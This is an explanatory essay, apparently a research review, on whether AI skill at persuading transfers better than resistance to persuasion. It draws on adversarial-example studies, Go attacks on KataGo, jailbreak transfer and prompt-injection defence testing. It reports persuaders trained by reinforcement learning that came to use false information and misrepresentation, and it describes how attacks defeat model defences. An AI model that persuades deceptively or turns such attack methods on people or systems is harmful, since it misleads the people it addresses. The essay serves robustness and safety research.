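# Why skill at influencing others may generalize better than resistance to being influenced

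## The claim and how it can be tested

Persuasion means changing what others believe or do by what one says to them. For most of history, both the persuader and the person being persuaded were human. Language models, programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text, now fill both roles too. They argue cases to people and other models, and people and other models argue with them, sometimes to get a false answer or a harmful action.

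Two skills are useful to such a system. Persuasive skill is how reliably it changes another party's stated answer or action by what it says, whether or not the new answer is true. Resistance is how reliably it keeps a correct answer or a sound course of action when another party argues against it. In both cases, the party trying to influence the other is the persuader, and the other is the target. The claim is that training in persuasive skill carries over to new people and subjects, while training in resistance mostly protects against what the system encountered in training.

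Telephone fraud is an everyday example of this. A caller who has learned to get people's bank details with a story about a blocked card can switch to a story about a lost parcel and still use most of his skills, such as sounding official and hurrying people. But a customer whose bank has taught her to hang up on blocked-card calls may do so every time and still pay a caller who claims she owes a fee for a lost parcel.

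### Three separate claims

People who discuss the asymmetry often treat three claims as one. The first is that influencing is easier than resisting, meaning that a persuader usually succeeds against a target of about the same ability. Running contests without training either side could settle this, at least for a given set of models and questions.

Another possible reason is that developers who make a model better at language and reasoning also make it more persuasive, but have to train resistance separately. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, holds the first half of this view. He argues that every improvement in language and reasoning makes AI better at influencing people, and notes that nobody had specifically trained GPT-4 to manipulate when it proved more persuasive in debate than human opponents. His argument leaves open whether resistance improves in the same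 way. The claim about persuasion is also unsettled. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) raises the question whether the gains come from the size of the model or from post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from raw text. If they come mostly from post-training, persuasive skill needs additional training too.

Transfer is improvement on cases that differ from the training cases. The claim is that a persuader's improvement transfers further than a resister's. Only training runs followed by tests on new cases can show this.

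Influencing others could be harder than resisting influence, and skill at it could still generalize better. A beginner at telephone fraud may fail on nineteen calls out of twenty, yet apply what little skill he has equally well to each new story. Persuasion and resistance might also both improve with general ability but respond quite differently to special training. Evidence that models are easy to fool therefore supports the claim that influencing is easier than resisting, but it neither supports nor weakens the claim that skill at influencing transfers better.

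### How developers train either skill

The same training methods can be used for both skills. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as transcripts of good arguments or of firm replies to bad ones. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A persuader might earn a point whenever its target gives in, and a resister whenever it holds on to a correct answer. Preference training uses pairs of replies, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards that one.

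In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) used preference training to make persuaders. For each of 3,000 facts set aside for training, the model wrote messages in different persuasive styles, such as invoking authority or repeating the claim, and the researchers recorded which messages worked on the listening model. They then trained the persuader on pairs of one successful and one failed message, dropping facts for which every style had worked or every style had failed.

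### Measuring persuasion and resistance

The measures that Ju and colleagues use are the usual ones. They start from a fact, for instance that Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and give the persuader the job of convincing the listener that he worked in Paris. The listener reads the message and answers the question. The persuasion success rate P is the share of cases in which the target ends on the persuader's answer, and resistance is whatever remains:

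P = cases in which the target ends on the persuader's answer ÷ all cases

R = 1 − P

If the persuader wins 30 cases out of 100, P is 30% and R is 70%.

Applying the simple formula requires some choices. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) restricts its factual test to questions that the target answered correctly at the start, because a target that never knew the answer can't be talked out of it. For matters of opinion, it counts a shift of one step, such as from support to neutrality, and excludes full reversals, to avoid treating a partial softening the same as a complete change of side. A stricter rule would have made every target look more resistant.

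Some targets also change their stance when no one tries to persuade them. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) measured whether a change of stance lasted through eight unrelated exchanges. It compared tactics, such as appeals to logic, credibility or emotion, with a condition that used no tactic. For the GPT and Mistral models in the study, every tactic produced more lasting changes than the condition with no tactic. The Llama model changed its stance most often with no tactic. Scoring that model on its raw rate of change would credit the persuader with changes that came from the target's own instability, so P needs a baseline. R is also flawed because it gives a perfect score to a target that never changes its mind, even when the target is wrong and the argument is good.

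The larger difficulty is that P and R each depend on both the persuader and the target, so neither is a property of one model. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), one trained persuader won acceptance from Qwen3-14B in 52% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. Even the ranking of persuaders can change with the target. When Ju and colleagues had four models play both roles, Falcon, a small open model, was the most successful persuader against itself and Qwen, while Qwen was the most successful against GPT-4o and Llama.

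The test set-up matters at least as much. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), one persuasion method running on DeepSeek succeeded in 37% of cases on the study's own benchmark and in 89% to 100% on three others, each with its own protocol. So whether a study finds influencing easier than resisting depends a good deal on who picked the questions and the targets.

Persuasion may not be a single skill. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared eight ways of scoring persuasion across fifteen models. Agreement averaged 0.45 between methods that used the same type of task (rational persuasion or manipulation) and 0.06 between methods that used different types. This gap could be due to chance, because there were few methods and the difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But it is still a reason to specify which type of persuasion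 a result concerns.

### New cases and the transfer ratio

A test case can differ from the training cases in target, topic, tactic or format. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) varied the target. It trained persuaders against a single Llama model, and they still showed gains against a Mistral and a Qwen model. The equivalent test for a resister uses a new persuader.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) tested whether persuaders' behavior carried over to new topics. The persuaders trained by reinforcement learning on 1,121 games built around cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, in which they chose what to present from a fixed set of evidence. They were then tested on house showings and nutrition advice. False information and misrepresentation, which had increased in training, also increased on these topics. This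 shows that habits transferred, which can happen without the persuaders becoming more successful on the new topics.

A test might introduce a new tactic, such as using a fake expert against a resister that has practised only against emotional appeals, or a new format, such as a long conversation instead of a single message.

Changes of topic and tactic are not always separate. Ju and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with itself over two false claims. For the claim that Roth worked in Paris, invoking authority succeeded where presenting many arguments failed. Presenting many arguments worked better for the claim that the Royal Society of British Artists has Thai as its official language. A new topic may therefore change which tactic works best, and a resister that fails on the new topic may have failed because of the tactic.

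The transfer ratio puts a number on how much of the training survives such a change:

transfer ratio = gain on new cases ÷ gain on cases like those in training

In an invented example, a persuader's success rate rises from 20% to 80% on cases like those in its training and from 20% to 65% on new ones. The gains are 60 and 45 points, so the ratio of the gain on new cases to the gain on familiar ones is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. A resister's success rate also starts at 20% and rises to 80% on familiar cases, but it reaches only 35% on new ones, so its ratio is 15 ÷ 60, or 0.25. Both systems improved equally on familiar cases, but the persuader improved three times as much on new ones.

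Calculating the ratio requires four scores on each side, and published studies often omit some of them. The persuader that trained against Qwen3-14B succeeded in 52% of cases against that model and 75% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna may have been easier to persuade from the start, so the higher score doesn't show that the persuader's skill grew when it moved to the new target. Checking this requires the persuader's score against Luna before training.

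The ratio is useless when the gain it divides by is small or negative. In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, preference training raised Llama's success rate from 29.0% to 30.2% when nobody told the model which style to use, and lowered Qwen's from 44.4% to 40.8%.

### Where the idea comes from

Writers on AI safety discussed the balance between persuasion and defence before there were experiments of this kind to cite. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered what would happen as AI improved the means of influence, from software that analyses audiences to chatbots that persuade people. He gave several reasons why the balance might shift to favour persuaders, including faster feedback. In the past, people defended themselves by learning to recognise propaganda, and propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals, whereas the new tools could learn constantly from a whole population.

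However, Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, so he did not expect a huge overall shift. His argument is about how fast each side improves, not whether a defence learned against one tactic fails against the next.

A related argument on AI safety forums is that manipulation is easier to train than resistance. A developer can train a manipulator by checking whether the target was persuaded, but training a defender requires separating manipulation from useful advice, which is much harder to score. The reply was that if an attacker can foresee what a message will do to its reader, an equally capable defender can too, so recognizing manipulation should take about as much sophistication as producing it. If the reply is right, resistance should increase with general ability much as persuasion does.

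In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?*, Davidson (2022) proposed a programme of work to address this worry, which he later posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Developers would first train a persuader, in a secure environment, to convince people of statements already known to be true or false. A second system would study the transcripts and describe the manipulative techniques in terms people can understand. Developers would then train narrow detectors to recognize those techniques, warn people and monitor chatbots. Next, the persuader would try to convince people who have the detectors' help, and developers would repeat the cycle until it revealed no new techniques.

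Developers would repeat this process for every new generation of AI, so the plan depends little on one generation's detectors working against the next generation's techniques. The aim is to expose the detector beforehand to any technique a deployed system might use. Davidson admits that different techniques may work in different contexts, so a system could use one in deployment that never came up in testing. His remedy is to test often and in a wide range of circumstances.

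One reader objected on the forum that it was quite unclear whether resisting such techniques would be easier to teach than using them. Even if it were, knowledge of the techniques would remain dangerous until everyone had finished the training. Another reader asked about philosophy, which has no list of known truths to train on. A detector for philosophical manipulation would have to be trained on other subjects, and some tricks may be unique to philosophy. This objection does depend on whether skill at detecting manipulation transfers between subjects, and it concerns the questions a defender would have the least chance to practise on.

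### A matched experiment

A direct test of the transfer claim would train two copies of the same model, one to persuade and the other to resist, using the same topics, method, number of conversations and amount of computing. Each copy would practise against a fixed set of opponents, because opponents that learned during training would make the two copies' training differ. Before and after training, the experimenter would score both copies on new cases of the familiar kind and on cases unlike any that either had seen, changing the target, topic, tactic and format one at a time. A control that repeats the question to the target without any attempt at persuasion would show how often answers change on their own.

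The variety of practice must also match, which is harder to arrange. During reinforcement learning, a persuader can try many tactics and keep those that work, while a resister encounters only the tactics its opponents use. If the persuader then had the higher ratio, its more varied practice might be the whole explanation. A fair test would train the resister against opponents that use as many tactics as the persuader tried. The experimenter would also have to define what counts as a new tactic for the persuader, which can reuse familiar ones unless they are forbidden.

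*IB-RL* (2026) comes closest to this design. It trains two dialogue agents with opposed aims and examines whether their improvement carries over outside that pair. Because each agent adapts to the other, their training is hard to equate. A matched test would keep the opponents fixed.

If the transfer claim is right, the persuader should have a higher ratio than the resister on most of the four kinds of change and across several models. The gains on familiar cases must also be large enough for the ratios to be meaningful. Equal ratios would count against the claim, as would a gap that closes once the resister has practised against enough different tactics.

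## Why an attacker needs one success and a defender needs them all

A persuader with a hundred messages to choose from needs only one to work, while the target has to resist all hundred. Researchers studied this imbalance in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, well before language models could argue. An attacker takes a picture of a dog that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels slightly until the classifier gives a different answer, although a person still sees a dog. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Robustness, the classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer, corresponds to a target's resistance to persuasion.

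### Some inputs and every input

A threat model sets out which changes a defence has to withstand. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines it as a rule that assigns to each input x a set N(x), containing the inputs that an attacker may put in its place. Write f(x′) for the classifier's answer to an altered input x′, and y for the right answer. Then:

the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in N(x)

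the defence succeeds if f(x′) = y for every x′ in N(x)

For any given picture, either an attack exists or the defence holds, but the two take very different amounts of work to prove. One example proves that an attack exists, while proving that the defence holds means ruling out every picture the attacker could make, and there are usually far too many to search. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if the attacker may only raise or lower each number by one step or leave it alone, there are 3^3072 possible pictures, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

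The target has to withstand every message only when the persuader can search for one that works. When the persuader delivers one message per case, as in the measures P and R = 1 − P, neither side has a built-in advantage. Other rules can put the burden on the persuader. For example, a lawyer who needs a unanimous jury must convince all twelve jurors.

### The objective of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defender's task into a formula that a training program can work on:

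min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The picture is x, and its correct label is y. The attacker adds a change δ from S, the set of changes the threat model allows. S might contain every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small amount. The loss L grows as the network gives less weight to the correct label, and θ is the network's adjustable parameters. The expression "max over δ in S" gives the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. E averages this loss over pictures and labels from D, the population of pictures the network will face. "Min over θ" means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

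Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. For each picture, the program starts from a random allowed change and calculates which way to move each pixel to raise the loss. It moves the pixels a little in that direction, brings the result back inside S if it has left, and repeats this several times. This is called projected gradient descent (PGD). The program then adjusts the network to get the altered picture right.

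An attacker only has to solve the inner half of the problem, finding a change that fools the network, for one picture and a fixed network. The defender has to solve it again for each picture as the network changes during training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of methods for making existing image classifiers robust, used ten attack steps per picture, so training took about ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

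Under the strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues' networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. If the loss is low for every δ in S, no allowed change fools the network. But the formula doesn't cover changes outside S, so any protection the network gains against them is a by-product.

### What repeated attempts add

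Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each message has a 2% chance of succeeding (p = 2%) and the attacker sends 100 of them (k = 100), the probability that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The target therefore has about an 87% chance of giving in at least once. To bring that down to 10%, it would have to cut its failure rate per message from 2% to about 0.1%.

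The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the success rate is 2% because the target gives way to any message on two questions in a hundred and to none on the other 98. The first message then succeeds in 2% of cases, and the next 99 add nothing. Mądry and colleagues found something close to this when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, so repeating the attack did hardly more damage than running it once. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the calculation predicts.

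Limiting attempts also lowers the attacker's chance, from 87% to 6% in the example if the system locks an account after three failed tries. Detection can have a similar effect without a fixed limit. If each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of exposing the attacker and ending the contest, his chance of succeeding is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or 17%, even with unlimited attempts.

Even where the calculation holds, it measures only how easy attacking is and does not account for training. A program that sent random messages would do as well as a trained persuader if both had a 2% success rate per message. Suppose training raises a persuader's success rate per message from 1% to 2% on familiar topics but leaves it at 1% on new ones. The transfer ratio is zero, yet with 100 independent attempts the persuader still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once on a new topic. An observer who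 saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the skill had transferred.

The argument affects how to score the transfer of a defence, because a defence can transfer well on average and still fail in use. A resister might keep its full gain against nine new tactics and none of it against a tenth. If the tester averages over the ten tactics, the transfer ratio is 0.9. If the persuader can find out which tactic works and use only that one, the ratio is zero.

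### Why robust learning may need more data

A real difference in transfer requires something that makes robustness harder to learn from examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found such an obstacle in a very simple setting. Each example is a list of d numbers belonging to one of two classes. One class is centred on a point θ* and the other on the opposite point −θ*, with random noise scattering the examples around both. A typical coordinate of the centre has size about 1, while the noise in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4), which is 10 when d is 10,000. A single coordinate is therefore weak evidence of the class, but all of them together identify it.

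A learner that has seen one labelled example can use it as a template and check whether a new example points the same way. With high probability, this classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time. The template is mostly noise, but its noise is unrelated to the new example's noise, so the noise largely cancels out over thousands of coordinates.

An attacker who can shift every number by a small amount ε prevents that cancellation. He pushes each coordinate against the template, including those where the template contains nothing but noise, and all the small pushes add up. The learner needs a cleaner template, which means averaging over more examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number n required for robust learning satisfies, up to constant factors:

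ε²√d ÷ log d ≤ n ≤ ε²√d

For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly as √d, while ordinary learning takes a single example. When d is 10,000, √d is 100.

The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. Its proof uses a single change per class, which an attacker can compute from the training examples without seeing the classifier. In this setting, those changes often fool any classifier trained on the same examples.

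However, the gap depends on the data. In a second setting, every number is either +1 or −1. A classifier can round each number to the nearer of the two, which removes any change smaller than 1, and one example is again enough for robust learning. The experiments fit both results. Rounding reduced the data needed on MNIST, whose pictures are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR10. On CIFAR10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training pictures even under attack, but reached only 47% accuracy on new pictures under the same kind of attack.

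The theorem compares robust learning with ordinary learning, and doesn't cover how much data it takes to learn to attack. It also keeps the threat model the same for new examples. For someone resisting influence, this resembles facing a familiar tactic on a new question. So the theorem gives a reason why resistance might transfer poorly between topics, but it doesn't apply to new tactics.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, doubted that a shortage of data generally explains why classifiers lack robustness. They proved that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find it, given unlimited computing. The difficulty may be the amount of computation needed to find it. They constructed a task on which a simple method quickly learns an ordinary classifier, and a modest number of examples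 is enough in principle to identify a robust one. But to learn the robust classifier, any algorithm that relies on queries for averages over the data, as most learning algorithms do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the data's dimension, d.

This task was built to be hard, and nobody has shown that pictures or arguments resemble it. Limits on computing can also work against the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructed a task in which a defender can be robust against an attacker with limited computing power, but not against one with unlimited computing power. Both results only prove that such tasks exist, so theory leaves open which side computational hardness usually favours.

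### What happened with image classifiers

Early work on images seemed to show the asymmetry clearly. Attackers could make an adversarial example on one classifier and use it to fool another. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) measured this by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Images made on one classifier with standard training fooled four others in 71% to 93% of cases. But success depended a good deal on how the attacker's own classifier was trained, and with one alternative method the rates were only 16% to 23%.

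*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) offers an explanation for why the same adversarial change can fool different classifiers. Under its assumptions about how the data arise, two classifiers that are both nearly always right must agree on nearly every input, and the paper proves that they can then be fooled by the same changes.

Defences generalized less well. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against one type of attack at a time and tested them on all five types in the study. Some attacks altered pixel values within a limit, while others warped the picture or altered its compressed form. Training against strong warping improved accuracy against it but lowered accuracy against every other type.

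In a larger study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), the same group added attacks that cover a picture with artificial fog, snow or patterned noise. Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the accuracy of a network trained against that attack, so 100 means the two are equal. The study reports scores before and after training for both familiar and unseen attacks, which is enough to calculate a transfer ratio. In the table, "per pixel" means training against changes with a limit on each pixel, and "overall" means training against changes with a limit on their total size.

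| Training attack and size limit | Score on that attack | Average score on six unseen attacks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, 4 | 7.3 → 72.1 | 14.0 → 42.3 | 0.44 |
| Per pixel, 16 | 7.3 → 89.1 | 14.0 → 37.5 | 0.29 |
| Per pixel, 32 | 7.3 → 88.1 | 14.0 → 31.8 | 0.22 |
| Overall, 600 | 17.2 → 71.6 | 14.0 → 40.0 | 0.48 |
| Overall, 2,400 | 17.2 → 88.5 | 14.0 → 50.7 | 0.51 |

Only between a fifth and a half of the robustness gain transferred to attacks the network hadn't seen. Training harder against per-pixel changes eventually weakened robustness to unseen attacks. Raising the per-pixel limit from 4 to 16 improved the score on the familiar attack by 17 points but reduced the average on unseen attacks by almost 5. Networks trained against overall changes instead kept about half of their gain even at high strength.

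Training against every known type of attack at once cannot always solve this. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives an example in which each input has one strong clue, which is usually right, and many weak clues that are reliable only in combination. Small changes to every clue can overturn the weak ones but not the strong one, while a single large change can reverse the strong clue but barely affects the total of the weak ones. A classifier that relies on either kind of clue is therefore vulnerable to one of the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

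Results on real pictures were usually less extreme. Training a network against several types of attack at once typically added 5 to 10 percentage points of error, compared with training against each type alone. The exception was MNIST, where a network trained against three types of attack kept only about 50% accuracy. Training had masked the signal that some attack methods follow, so the network looked robust until the researchers used methods that don't need that signal. They also showed that combining a small rotation with a little pixel noise can do more damage than either does alone. A defence that covers every tactic on a list may therefore still fail against a mixture of them.

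The evidence for the transfer claim is weaker than it looks, because the attack studies changed the target and kept the tactic, whereas the defence studies changed the tactic. A comparable defence test would keep the same kind of change to the input but use a different attacker. Mądry and colleagues ran such a test, using adversarial examples made without direct access to their networks. The networks scored more than 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR10, compared with 89% and 46% when the attacker had full access. Their robustness carried over to new attackers as long as the type of change stayed the same.

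### Recent work on unforeseen attacks

Defending against new tactics remains difficult. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to build a single model that withstands many threats and describes the gains as limited. New training objectives improve only marginally on ordinary adversarial training. Larger networks and combinations of several networks require too much computing to be practical.

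Malware detectors trained against one attack can remain vulnerable to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained detectors against PGD, which here slightly alters every pixel in an image made from a program file, or against MalGuise, which makes a few changes to the program itself and keeps its structure intact. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD gave no consistent improvement against MalGuise. The study concludes that a detector can be called robust only against a particular threat.

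*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports more encouraging results. It trained classifiers in 1,440 configurations to resist per-pixel changes, then tested them on other attacks and on ordinary damage such as blur and noise. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up a picture from small patches, often did best when first trained on large labelled datasets. What a network learns before adversarial training seems to affect how well its robustness generalizes.

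*Generalist++* (2025) combined several networks that had specialised in different tasks and found better resistance to brightness changes, blur and other unfamiliar damage. The version with more specialists did better on all four test datasets. This shows transfer to unfamiliar conditions but not to an opponent, who would look for the network's weak points.

### The Go experiments

Go is a good place to look for a robust AI system. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs are far stronger than any human, each turn allows only a limited set of moves, and the programs learn by playing against themselves, so they have faced an opponent from the start.

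In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but had no access to the network's parameters. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

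The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this mistake, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computing. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring, and it won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Human amateurs could easily beat this adversary, because it had learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo rather than to play Go well.

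This is strong evidence that attacking can be easier than defending, but the transfer results suggest that skill at attacking may not generalize well. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An untrained adversary almost always loses, so these win rates are close to the adversary's gains from training. Ignoring any differences in how far the programs looked ahead, its transfer ratio to Leela Zero was about 0.06.

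People had much more success with the same idea. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players used the method against further programs. Many programs shared the weakness, but exploiting it in a new one required the ability to adjust the plan. A language model that can reword an appeal to suit its listener may resemble the expert more than the adversary, though the Go results don't show whether it does.

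KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each.

After KataGo trained on the positions, the original adversary no longer won any games against it. With further training, that adversary won 92% of games using only a slight variation on its old strategy. This training used 8% as much computing as the defence. Another adversary found a completely different trick, which involved getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

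For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round they trained KataGo until it beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. An adversary from outside the arms race, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so the arms race gave some protection.

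The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. Nearly all the successful attacks in the study still relied on a ring of stones. People found the variations no harder to handle than the original attack, but the networks didn't generalize to them. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that the defences' robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries".

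The adversaries, however, had an advantage unrelated to transfer. The researchers froze each defence and then trained an adversary specifically to beat it. When KataGo trained last, it won, and over the nine rounds its defences took only an eighteenth as much computing as the attacks. Neither side's skill held up well against an opponent that had trained more recently.

The later adversaries could still beat earlier versions of KataGo, although their training data no longer included games against those versions. This favours the transfer claim, but only weakly, because each adversary developed from one that had trained against the earlier versions. KataGo's success against earlier adversaries is more simply explained by its training data, which still included games against all of them.

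A later result suggests that a better network design might help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers and tested the network on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' ring attack. The attack's estimated probability of success was 24%, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. The mixed network had no special training against rings, which makes the gain more interesting than one from studying the attack. But the test used only old games, and Tseng and colleagues' results show that good performance against an old attack is weak evidence of good performance against a new one.

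Results from simpler games are mixed. In a two-player game in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best player from each training method tested eventually lost more than half its games to a program trained to exploit it while it stayed fixed. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), however, longer training made an AI player of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, much harder to exploit. Programs trained to beat an early version of the player earned about 1.0 units per round, while those trained to beat later versions earned about 0.25. The player had practised only against itself, so in this case it became more resistant as its general skill improved.

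### Attacks that don't transfer and defences that do

Attacks don't always transfer to new targets as easily as they did between image classifiers. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) studied more than 40 models that take both pictures and text. It found universal jailbreaks, single images that got the attacked models to answer many different harmful requests, but these images largely failed on other models. Transfer partly succeeded between models that had started from identical parameters and differed only in some of their later training. Even then, it could fail if the models had gone through different numbers of training stages. Earlier researchers had found strings of text that jailbroke several leading language models at once, so transfer seems to depend heavily on the type of input.

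Some defences also protect models against attacks they weren't trained on. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that rate texts, including reward models, which supply the scores used in reinforcement learning. Standard adversarial training, which swaps words or makes other small changes, didn't reliably protect them against an attacker who inserts whole passages. But reward models trained against inserted passages also became more robust to word swaps, even more than those trained with a standard method aimed at small changes. In the study's search models, training on insertions typically carried over less to other attacks.

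*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) provides the strongest counterexample. It trained a language model to refuse harmful requests while a second model learned to attack it, then tested the defender against three established jailbreak methods. The training attacker's success rate fell from 55.6% to 11.3%, a drop of 44.3 points. Success rates for the three outside methods fell by 36 to 39 points, from 45–62% to 7–25%. This gives transfer ratios of 0.82 to 0.88, far above any in the image experiments.

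Two things may explain the difference. The attacker kept changing during training, so the defender practised against a wide range of attacks. Two of the outside methods also write readable prompts, as the training attacker did, so their attacks may not have been very new to the defender. The outside methods searched for prompts that worked on the finished model, but the experiment didn't train a new attacker against it. In Go, attackers trained against the finished defences defeated them.

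A defender can also stop trying to recognize attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. It keeps rewriting the instructions until they get past the defence in place, so it can also adapt to a detector trained on its earlier rewrites. The strongest defences in its tests restricted which sources an agent may use for the details of its actions, such as the address for a payment. These defences don't have to generalize to new wording because they don't depend on the wording. A target that has to judge an argument can't protect itself this way, because it has to take in the argument first.

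## Why resistance must reject bad arguments and still accept good ones

A persuader only has to move the target to a chosen answer, but the target can go wrong either by giving up a right answer because of a bad argument or by keeping a wrong answer despite a good one. A bank customer who hangs up on every caller will never lose money to a telephone fraudster, but she will also miss her bank's call warning that someone is emptying her account.

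Because R counts only the first kind of mistake, a developer who trains a system to raise R may end up with one that rejects every correction, even good ones. A fair score must also include receptiveness, how reliably a target abandons a wrong answer after a good correction.

### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory distinguishes the two kinds of mistake. It grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War (Stafford, *Helping people spot misinformation*). An operator who reports every blip as a plane misses no planes but raises many false alarms.

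Suppose that a target hears equal numbers of good and bad arguments:

| Target | Bad arguments rejected | Good arguments accepted | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Weighs arguments | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Weighs arguments, but is stricter | 95% | 52% | 73% |

Discrimination is how well a target separates good arguments from bad ones. Bias is its tendency to accept or reject arguments of either kind. The first two targets have no discrimination and opposite biases. The last two have the same discrimination, although the table doesn't make this obvious.

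To calculate both quantities, let H be the share of good arguments that the target accepts and F the share of bad arguments that it accepts. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(20%) = −0.84. Then:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A higher c means a stricter target. For the third target in the table, d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c is 0. For the fourth, d′ is still 1.68 but c is 0.80. The fourth target accepts only a quarter as many bad arguments as the third, entirely because it is harder to convince of anything. An experiment that tried only bad arguments would record this as a large improvement.

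In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng apply these measures to people who read true and false news. They recommend that every test include both kinds and that no intervention lower discrimination. They also calculate c separately for news that fits a person's beliefs and news that doesn't, because people tend to accept news more readily when it fits their beliefs.

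The best bias towards accepting or rejecting arguments depends on how many of the arguments a target meets are bad. If nine in ten are bad, a target that rejects everything is right 90% of the time and beats the target that scores 80%. A target that has practised among attackers may therefore learn to be strict and stay strict in ordinary conversations, where most corrections are sound. It would do badly there even if its ability to tell good arguments from bad had transferred in full.

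### What the trainer needs to know

Suppose a developer wants to train a persuader on the question of where Eugen Roth worked. The developer assigns it an answer, say Paris, and gives it a point whenever the target ends on Paris. To train the target, the developer has to know that Roth worked in Munich. Write a for the target's final answer, p for the answer assigned to the persuader and y for the right answer:

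persuader's reward = 1 if a = p, otherwise 0

target's reward = 1 if a = y, otherwise 0

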